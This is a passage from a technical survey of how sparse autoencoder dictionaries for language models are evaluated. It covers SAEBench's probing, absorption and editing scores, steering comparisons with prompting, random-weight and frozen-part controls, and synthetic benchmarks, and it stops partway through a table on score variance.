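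Even expert raters can accept a plausible but wrong label if they see only one-sided evidence. For example, a rater who sees only "don't stop" and "can't stop" could reasonably accept the label "stop". Liu and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by having a language model write passages that narrowly fail to match each description. For the first descriptions of 250 latents, about 20% of these passages made the latent fire anyway, compared with about 7% after the system revised the descriptions in response to such failures. Human raters could catch the same errors if their test passages included similar near misses, along with examples of the concept collected without checking whether the latent fires.

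## Probing, editing and steering tasks compared with simpler methods

A latent can have a description that experts accept and still be of no practical use. Researchers therefore test dictionaries on tasks with a measurable result, such as detecting a subject in text or removing a piece of knowledge from a model. They choose the concepts in advance, so these tests can penalize a dictionary for lacking a concept, which tests that start from its latents can't do. Simpler methods can also solve many of these tasks, so the significance of a dictionary's score depends partly on how well those methods do.

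### How SAEBench's tests work

SAEBench, from Karvonen and colleagues, has eight scores: loss recovered, an automated interpretability score, and six that use known concepts. The researchers trained more than 200 autoencoders in seven designs: the original ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-annealing. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000.

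Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can detect a concept, using 35 classification tasks that include professions, languages and product categories. For each concept, the tester averages every latent's activation over the tokens of each text, then picks the latent whose average differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. A simple classifier learns to detect the concept from that latent alone, and the score is its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. A latent that fires on only a tenth of dog passages would score badly, because the test includes dog passages whether or not the latent fires on them.

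The absorption test uses the first letters of words:

1. Train a classifier on the model's activations to recognise tokens that begin with, say, S. Its direction $p$ stands in for the model's own "starts with S" feature.
2. Find the latent that best detects the same tokens. If a second latent raises the $F_1$ score by more than 0.03, count it as a main latent too, and continue in the same way.
3. On test tokens that the classifier gets right, add up what the main latents contribute along $p$.
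4. If this is less than the activation itself contains, calculate how much of the dictionary's contribution comes from other latents:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, the score for that token is 0.75. SAEBench reports one minus the average score, so higher is better. In the published settings, any other latent with a positive contribution, however small, counts, so chance overlaps between directions can make absorption look worse than it is.

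Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training biographies are all of male professors or female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The tester sets to zero the latents that matter most for predicting gender, usually 20 of them, and measures how well the classifier now identifies professions when both jobs include men and women:

$$S = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{A^* - A_0}$$

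Here $A_0$ is the accuracy before the change, $A_1$ the accuracy after it, and $A^*$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on professions. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5. A high score requires a few latents to hold nearly all the gender information and little else. Absorption makes a high score harder to reach, because zeroing a general latent doesn't remove the information that more specific latents now hold in its place.

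Targeted probe perturbation applies the same idea to several classes at once. The tester trains a classifier for each class, finds the latents most relevant to each, and zeroes one group at a time. If $D_{ij}$ is the accuracy that the classifier for class $j$ loses when the latents for class $i$ are zero, the score is

$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{ij}$$

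If zeroing the latents for each profession lowers the accuracy of that profession's classifier by 20 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by 2, the score is 0.18.

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adopted from earlier work, tests whether one fact about an entity can be edited without changing the others. The tester encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the strengths of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. A training procedure selects the latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

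To test unlearning, the tester finds latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones. The tester sets the top 10 or 20 to a negative value whenever they fire while the model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. SAEBench reports the lowest accuracy on these questions among the settings that preserve more than 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. Gemma-2-2B's original accuracy was high enough to make this result meaningful on only one of the available test sets.

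RAVEL and unlearning can succeed when a concept is spread over many latents, since pushing a few important ones may be enough to change the output. The two tests that set latents to zero are stricter, because any latent the tester overlooks still carries the concept.

### Better reconstruction did not mean better task scores

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best results on five of the eight scores: sparse probing, absorption, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. But Matryoshka scored worse on loss recovered than TopK and BatchTopK, so a developer looking only at reconstruction would have rejected it.

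The rankings of other designs also depended on the metric. Gated autoencoders reconstructed better than P-annealing ones but had more absorption. The original ReLU design was the worst at reconstruction, but with an L0 above 200 it was the best at detecting concepts from a single latent.

The effect of dictionary size also depended on the metric. Larger dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but in most designs they scored worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka was the exception, with only slightly more absorption and generally better removal at larger sizes.

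Matryoshka's advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200. Its lead on spurious correlation removal did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions less reliably. Sparse probing scores were so close that they hardly distinguished the designs. A 2026 audit has since tested how reliable SAEBench's scores are. The finding that reconstruction is a poor guide is better supported than any exact ranking, since it rests on several cases where better reconstruction went with worse task scores.

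### Why a task score needs a baseline

These results mostly compare autoencoders with one another. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues also tested single coordinates of the activation, which scored 0.65, and every autoencoder did significantly better. This is good evidence that latents correspond to concepts better than raw coordinates do. Showing that autoencoders are worth using to detect concepts would require comparing them with the obvious alternative, a classifier that uses the whole activation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of their tasks, but kept those tasks so the suite would cover a wide range of criteria.

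*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoder latents on 113 classification datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to telling whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, the researchers recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token and chose the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They then trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those latents and compared it with five methods that used the activations directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

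To measure what the autoencoder added, the researchers simulated a practitioner choosing among methods, first without autoencoder classifiers and then with them. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and the researchers score that method on separate test data. They called this comparison a "quiver of arrows", with each method an arrow. Choosing on validation data prevents a lucky test result from counting as an advantage.

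With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected interpretable latents to help more in difficult conditions, so they tested four:

- **Scarce data.** Training sets ranged from 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement at any size.
- **Class imbalance.** Between 5% and 95% of the examples contained the concept. Again there was no meaningful improvement.
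- **Label noise.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so they compared one autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.
- **Covariate shift.** The test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. On eight datasets, logistic regression usually coped better.

One latent that helps explain the last result had the description "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, but only 0.64 in French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The description was therefore too broad, which a test on English text alone would not have revealed. Another latent detected items connected with Italy with an area of 0.989, although its automated description was "names of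 researchers and scientific authors".

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoders. It used each latent's highest value across the text, but its baseline used the highest value of each activation coordinate, which is a poor way to summarise activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also used each latent's highest value and tested the method on 60 datasets. Autoencoders beat classifiers based on the last token on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to.

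A latent that fired on ungrammatical text did help the researchers find sentences that a standard dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical, but logistic regression then found such sentences too. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples. Their overall accuracy on corrected labels was about the same, so the latent must have been less accurate on the rest.

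### Google DeepMind's tests on harmful intent

Language models often need to recognise disguised harmful requests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether autoencoders help with this. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to get past a model's safeguards, and others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

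An ordinary linear classifier was nearly perfect on both sets. A single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents fit it and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the changed set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These classifiers drew on all the latents but still did significantly worse on the changed prompts than classifiers trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent. A loss like this can have little effect on explained variance if the lost direction accounts for little of the total variation.

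Smith and colleagues at DeepMind decided to deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders because of their own results, others' poor results in probing, steering and unlearning, and known problems such as absorption and low sensitivity. They had found autoencoders helpful for noticing accidental differences between datasets, and they still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour. However, they thought the field had invested too much in autoencoders, and they advised researchers to study the method's faults instead of pursuing better reconstruction at a given L0.

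Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of SAEBench, objected that probing doesn't test the main claim about autoencoders. Marks argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers than the full activations. The experiments tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, and it may not, for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the dataset's definition, which would lower the score of a latent that faithfully represents the model's concept.

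A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap implied that the dictionary lacked the right concept, either because harmful intent was not a single concept in the model or because the autoencoder had failed to learn it. The test on reconstructions supports the second explanation to some extent, because it doesn't require one latent per concept. But Marks's objection still applies to the tests with one latent or 20, because their failure could mean either that the dictionary is poor or that the model represents the concept in many parts.

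### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing. A dictionary built from labelled concepts can help show what is achievable. If it succeeds where a learned dictionary fails, the learned dictionary is probably the problem. If both fail, the task may be a poor test.

In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda built supervised dictionaries for a task that researchers already understood well in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Because they knew how the model does this, they could choose the relevant information for a dictionary to represent and compare that dictionary with what autoencoders had learned. In a separate workshop paper that year, Makelov reported that autoencoders matched supervised features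 when steering the model on this task.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that the approach needs detailed knowledge of the task, which limits how widely researchers can use it. Venhoff and colleagues later tried to remove that limit with SAGE, which finds the relevant parts of a model automatically and then computes supervised dictionaries for them. For RAVEL, SAEBench includes a related comparison with a supervised method that learned its own directions. That method scored 0.87, which gives autoencoder scores a realistic upper reference as well as a lower one.

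### Steering compared with prompts and simple directions

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. It tests whether a latent's direction has the effect its label suggests, which a detection test cannot do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of detecting concepts and steering on two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The concepts came from automated descriptions of the latents.

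A simple alternative is difference-in-means. It takes the average activation on text that has the concept and subtracts the average on text that doesn't:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Steering adds $\alpha w$ to each activation, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering with a latent uses the latent's decoder direction in place of $w$. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept, written by GPT-4o-mini and the Gemma models.

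For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly would therefore fail. Averaged over both models and all layers, the results were:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
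|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

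Poor labels explain much of the detection result. Using labelled examples to choose a latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, though a classifier that counted words did almost as well. Better detection didn't improve steering. The linear classifier was one of the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of latent, so the gap between recognising a concept and producing it also occurs outside autoencoders.

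Prompting had an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means lacked that advantage and still steered better than the latents, although its score of 0.239 out of 2 was also low. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the latents' descriptions partly explain their poor results, since the descriptions tend to concern particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

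### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption among researchers that autoencoders with clearer latents also give better control. They used 90 autoencoders on three language models, with five designs and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability as in SAEBench and steering as in AxBench, then checked whether both scores ranked the autoencoders the same way.

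Kendall's rank coefficient between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries, with a coefficient of 0.54 when L0 was about 50. When L0 was about 520 or 820, the coefficients were slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

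Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well by amplifying each one and measuring how much the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens changed. Selecting the latents with the largest changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The paper reports a 52.5% improvement over the best earlier selection method, but its average scores for the three models imply about 30%. The researchers also tried several subsets of latents for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which may inflate the gains.

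After selection, the researchers found almost no relationship between interpretability and the improvement in steering (−0.07), and concluded that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. This conclusion is too strong, because they compared interpretability with each autoencoder's percentage gain rather than its final score. An autoencoder that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretability could still be related to how well the selected latents steer.

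### Choosing latents more carefully

These gains suggest that AxBench partly measured how well people pick latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov also support this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They found that a latent's influence on the output predicted how well it steers much better than the text that activates it did, and that choosing latents by influence closed most of the gap with other methods. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same selection method raised steering scores by 71–80%, but only to between 0.23 and 0.29. In AxBench, difference-in-means scored 0.239 and prompting scored 0.894.

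Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results by replacing the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject, such as "baseball". They labeled each latent with the tag that best matched the posts on which it often fired, then kept the 50 best matches among latents that had at least a minimum influence on the output. On Gemma-2-9B, labels from several of the sites gave steering scores similar to AxBench's LoRA result, but below prompting.

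The comparison with LoRA needs care because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen's stronger evidence is that latents came close to prompting on the same labels when outputs were rated for including the concept. This shows that some latents, chosen from a dictionary of about 131,000, have the effect expected from their labels, but not that a typical latent does.

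They also found, to their surprise, that leaving out the test of influence on the output made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' finding that the inputs on which a latent fires have little predictive power. One possible explanation is that matching human tags very closely is a stricter requirement than having a plausible automated description.

Other recent work tries to predict which latents will steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and that adding the related latents a concept has split into may help. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used only the decoder's weights to measure how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is and how similar its nearest neighbours are. These measures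 partly predicted how strongly one must steer with the latent to get a fixed effect, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude. The predictions were weaker in late layers. On Qwen3-8B, they could separate latents that steer from those that don't, but couldn't rank the ones that do.

There is less evidence that newer designs will close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that probing improved slightly over time, but not by a statistically significant amount. Smith and colleagues found Matryoshka's progress on absorption encouraging. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the probing researchers said it was reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of autoencoders, but that this was different from believing the current ones are great.

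### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give a different reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept the poor results but dispute how widely they apply, because probing, steering and unlearning all start with a concept that someone has already named. Other methods unsurprisingly do better on such tasks. A classifier can be trained on the original activation, which contains more information than the reconstruction, and a prompt can name the concept directly.

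Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes people click on news headlines. A classifier for "protest" helps only if someone has already thought of protests. With a dictionary trained on headlines, the researcher gets a list of candidate concepts, such as protests and "how to" questions, and can check which of them predict clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite positive results on this kind of task and on describing the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

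A dictionary doesn't have to be complete or unique to suggest hypotheses. If it suggests that headlines about protests attract more clicks, a researcher can test that on new headlines without using the dictionary. The negative results matter more when an auditor wants to conclude that a model lacks a harmful concept. The autoencoders in the DeepMind study lost information about harmful intent, so failing to find a concept in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

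Autoencoders used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler methods. A DeepMind researcher discussing the team's results said it was still unclear whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Marks noted that ordinary semantic search had done well in an exercise where teams investigated a model with a hidden fault. Marks sees more promise in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. For example, if a classifier is trained only on male professors and female nurses, a person could read the descriptions of the latents and switch off those about gender. Even in this case, deleting gendered words from the text worked well, which Marks took as a sign that the task had been easier than it looked.

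## Synthetic data and random controls that test the audits themselves

A low score may mean that the dictionary is poor or that the score is a poor measure of quality. To find out which, researchers can test the score on dictionaries whose quality they already know. Some build artificial activations from known features, so they can check which features a dictionary recovered. Others leave part of an autoencoder or a model random, so that it can't have learned much. A useful score should be high for the good dictionaries and clearly lower for the random ones.

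### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active in each sample. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so dictionary size and sparsity matched the data. The features fired independently, which removed the usual causes of absorption and hedging.

When all the features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance. Yet BatchTopK had directions that matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to recover them.

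In a more realistic version, the rarest features fired about three times in a million samples and the most common in about 6% of samples. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance alone did not distinguish them, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

The low recovery is less surprising given that, with this frequency distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance with these features alone, and it loses little by misrepresenting the rest.

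The test is harsh in one respect, because 20 latents were active at once. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.098, so the Donoho–Elad theorem guarantees a unique sparse representation only for up to five active latents. The data also contained no noise, so the true dictionary could have explained all of the variance, and 71% would look mediocre by comparison. The highest achievable score for a language model is unknown, so the same 71% could not be judged this way.

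### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked instead whether the usual scores drop when an autoencoder can't learn properly. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
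- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so what each latent responds to is arbitrary. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The paper's summary compares the restricted versions with fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different restricted versions, however. For BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

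| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

None of the restricted versions matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was the worst at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing and nearly matched it on interpretability, but did worse on probing. The frozen encoder did worse on every measure, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. A few of its latents still looked convincing when the researchers read the passages that activated them.

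Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at another layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders in general is therefore too strong. But the gaps are small considering how little some of these versions could learn. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder kept about 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing.

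This is partly because each score examines only part of the autoencoder. Probing depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder trained normally when the decoder was frozen. Freezing the encoder is therefore the stricter control for probing, and it still kept about 62% of the advantage over guessing. Random latents can beat guessing because the tester picks the best of 73,728 for each concept. The best of that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given concept, compared with a typical value of 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues likewise conclude that the size of a dictionary can inflate its probing score.

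The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature. The researchers calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any random starting direction is below one in $10^{315}$, but this rules out only an exact match, not a partial one. They also tested stricter limits. When they required a cosine of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature, explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The two task scores were therefore not very sensitive to how far training could turn the directions.

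Editing scores need caution because an edit that changes nothing would still score about 0.5 for leaving the other facts alone. One frozen-decoder autoencoder on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. At the second Gemma layer, every BatchTopK version, trained or restricted, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Similar scores at these sites probably mean that none of the autoencoders could edit much. In the table above, the soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 is a real match, but the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only a little better than doing nothing.

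Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also leaves many decoder directions close to where they started. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. The encoder may account for most of the reconstruction by choosing well among nearly random directions, though the researchers don't claim to have confirmed this.

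They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three restricted versions on the same data and report the gap for each metric separately, with several seeds where possible. Separate gaps are more informative than a single pass or fail because each version did badly on different tests.

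### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the whole autoencoder normally but randomised the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. A second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and a third used Pythia's saved weights from before training. As a further control, they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which left nothing consistent to describe.

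For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random-weight versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two versions. Loss recovered could not be compared, because a model with random weights predicts text badly with or without a reconstruction in place of its activations.

In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower. An earlier Anthropic study also found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Another earlier study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse in the input. For example, a word like "serendipitous" is rare, while a useful chess concept such as a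 knight fork need not be.

A random network still gives each token its own recognisable activation, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on a single word. Such a latent is easy to describe and predict. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low if the latent fires on only one or two. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference because a correct description of a one-word latent scores as high as a correct description of an abstract one.

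Sparse structure can survive a random network for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same sparse features remain, with new directions $WD$. In toy experiments, a small random network with ReLU also seemed to make data sparser, even when the input had no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. They claim only that a high average interpretability score does not show that autoencoders have learned anything extra from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing extra.

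A test with labels can give a very different answer. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two vision models, the biomedical model BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3, and on those of a BiomedParse model with random weights. Each model had 32 autoencoder configurations:

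| Model | Explained variance | Classifying anatomy (area under the ROC curve) | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | 0.038–0.202 |
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | best about 0.82 | 0.036–0.394 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | best about 0.85 | 0.356–0.714 |

Some autoencoders for the random model reconstructed better than any for DINOv3 but were far worse at classifying anatomy. BiomedParse and DINOv3 scored 0.907 and 0.912 on the classification tasks with their full outputs instead of sparse latents.

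The monosemanticity score takes the ten images that activate a latent most strongly and multiplies the similarity of their sets of organs by a measure of how concentrated the images are on a few organs. The random model scores clearly below DINOv3, but its range overlaps with that of BiomedParse, so at least one BiomedParse configuration did no better than some with random weights. Wesp and colleagues nevertheless say that the random model falls well below both trained models. The classification gap is much clearer, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder, since they report full-output results only for the two trained models.

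### Why the two controls test different claims

Freezing part of an autoencoder tests whether a score depends on what the dictionary has learned. Randomising the model instead tests whether the score depends on what the model has learned, so a score can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose an autoencoder trained on a random language model learns one clean latent for each word. If the random model keeps words apart and does little else, this dictionary describes it correctly and deserves a high score. That score would not be evidence that the model has learned concepts. Heap and colleagues' result is therefore a problem for claims about learned computation, but not necessarily for comparisons between two dictionaries of the same model.

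On the medical images, classification clearly separated the trained models from the random one, but the experiment had no frozen autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether classification would separate a well-trained dictionary from a poor one. Korznikov and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would, because even random encoders did fairly well on their probing tasks.

Claiming that a dictionary reveals concepts a model learned requires both controls. In the experiments above, automated interpretability scores hardly changed with the soft-frozen decoder or, in large models, with random weights.

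### SynthSAEBench

Random controls show whether a score can detect a very bad dictionary. Researchers need a finer test to choose between two reasonable designs. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data has independent features, so it leaves out much of what makes real concepts hard to learn. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger synthetic dataset with more realistic structure as a standard benchmark.

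It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The features also have weak random correlations, and a few are much more common than the rest. About 34 features are active at a time. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

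The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses the same one-to-one matching as Song and colleagues' consistency score, but compares the dictionary with the true directions rather than with another dictionary. The $F_1$ score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature, so it also checks whether the latent fires at the right times.

Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on both measures despite reconstructing poorly, with a peak $F_1$ of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with labels to detect the 4,096 most common features, averaged an $F_1$ of 0.974. The comparison somewhat favours logistic regression, because the researchers tuned its threshold for each feature but counted a latent as firing at any strength above zero. Raising L0 made latents detect more true cases but also produce more false alarms, a trade-off earlier studies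 had found in language models.

The best reconstruction came from matching pursuit, the method in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. It recovered features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the same features overlap more. The other designs then explained less of the variance, as one would expect, but matching pursuit explained more. Its MCC and $F_1$ both fell, a drop that researchers could not have seen with a language model. Its more flexible encoder was apparently exploiting accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

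Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same data and got a different ranking. At an L0 of 20, TopK had the best reconstruction (0.897) and the best recovery, with an average closest cosine of 0.644. Matryoshka was worst on both, at 0.773 and 0.309. Reconstruction and recovery ranked all four designs the same way here, so reconstruction is not always misleading.

The disagreement over Matryoshka remains unexplained. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. They also changed Matryoshka's training to revive latents that had stopped firing, which helped most at low L0. A design's rank on this benchmark evidently depends on how carefully it is trained.

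Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Its features are straight directions by construction, which is what sparse autoencoders were designed for, so a design that fails here is very unlikely to work on a real model. They conclude that the problem lies in the designs and their training, not in the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. Their results show that current designs can fail even when the hypothesis is true, but not whether it is true of language models. They also acknowledge that nobody knows what number of features or strength of correlation the benchmark should imitate.

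### How much SAEBench scores vary by chance

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored. The audit covers the automated interpretability score, RAVEL, sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. It also covers sae-probes, a larger probing suite that SAEBench added later and that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five. Chanin tested how much the scores vary by chance, whether they behave sensibly as an autoencoder trains, and whether they agree with known features.

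For the first test, Chanin scored one published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. The autoencoder never changed, so any variation came from the scoring:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
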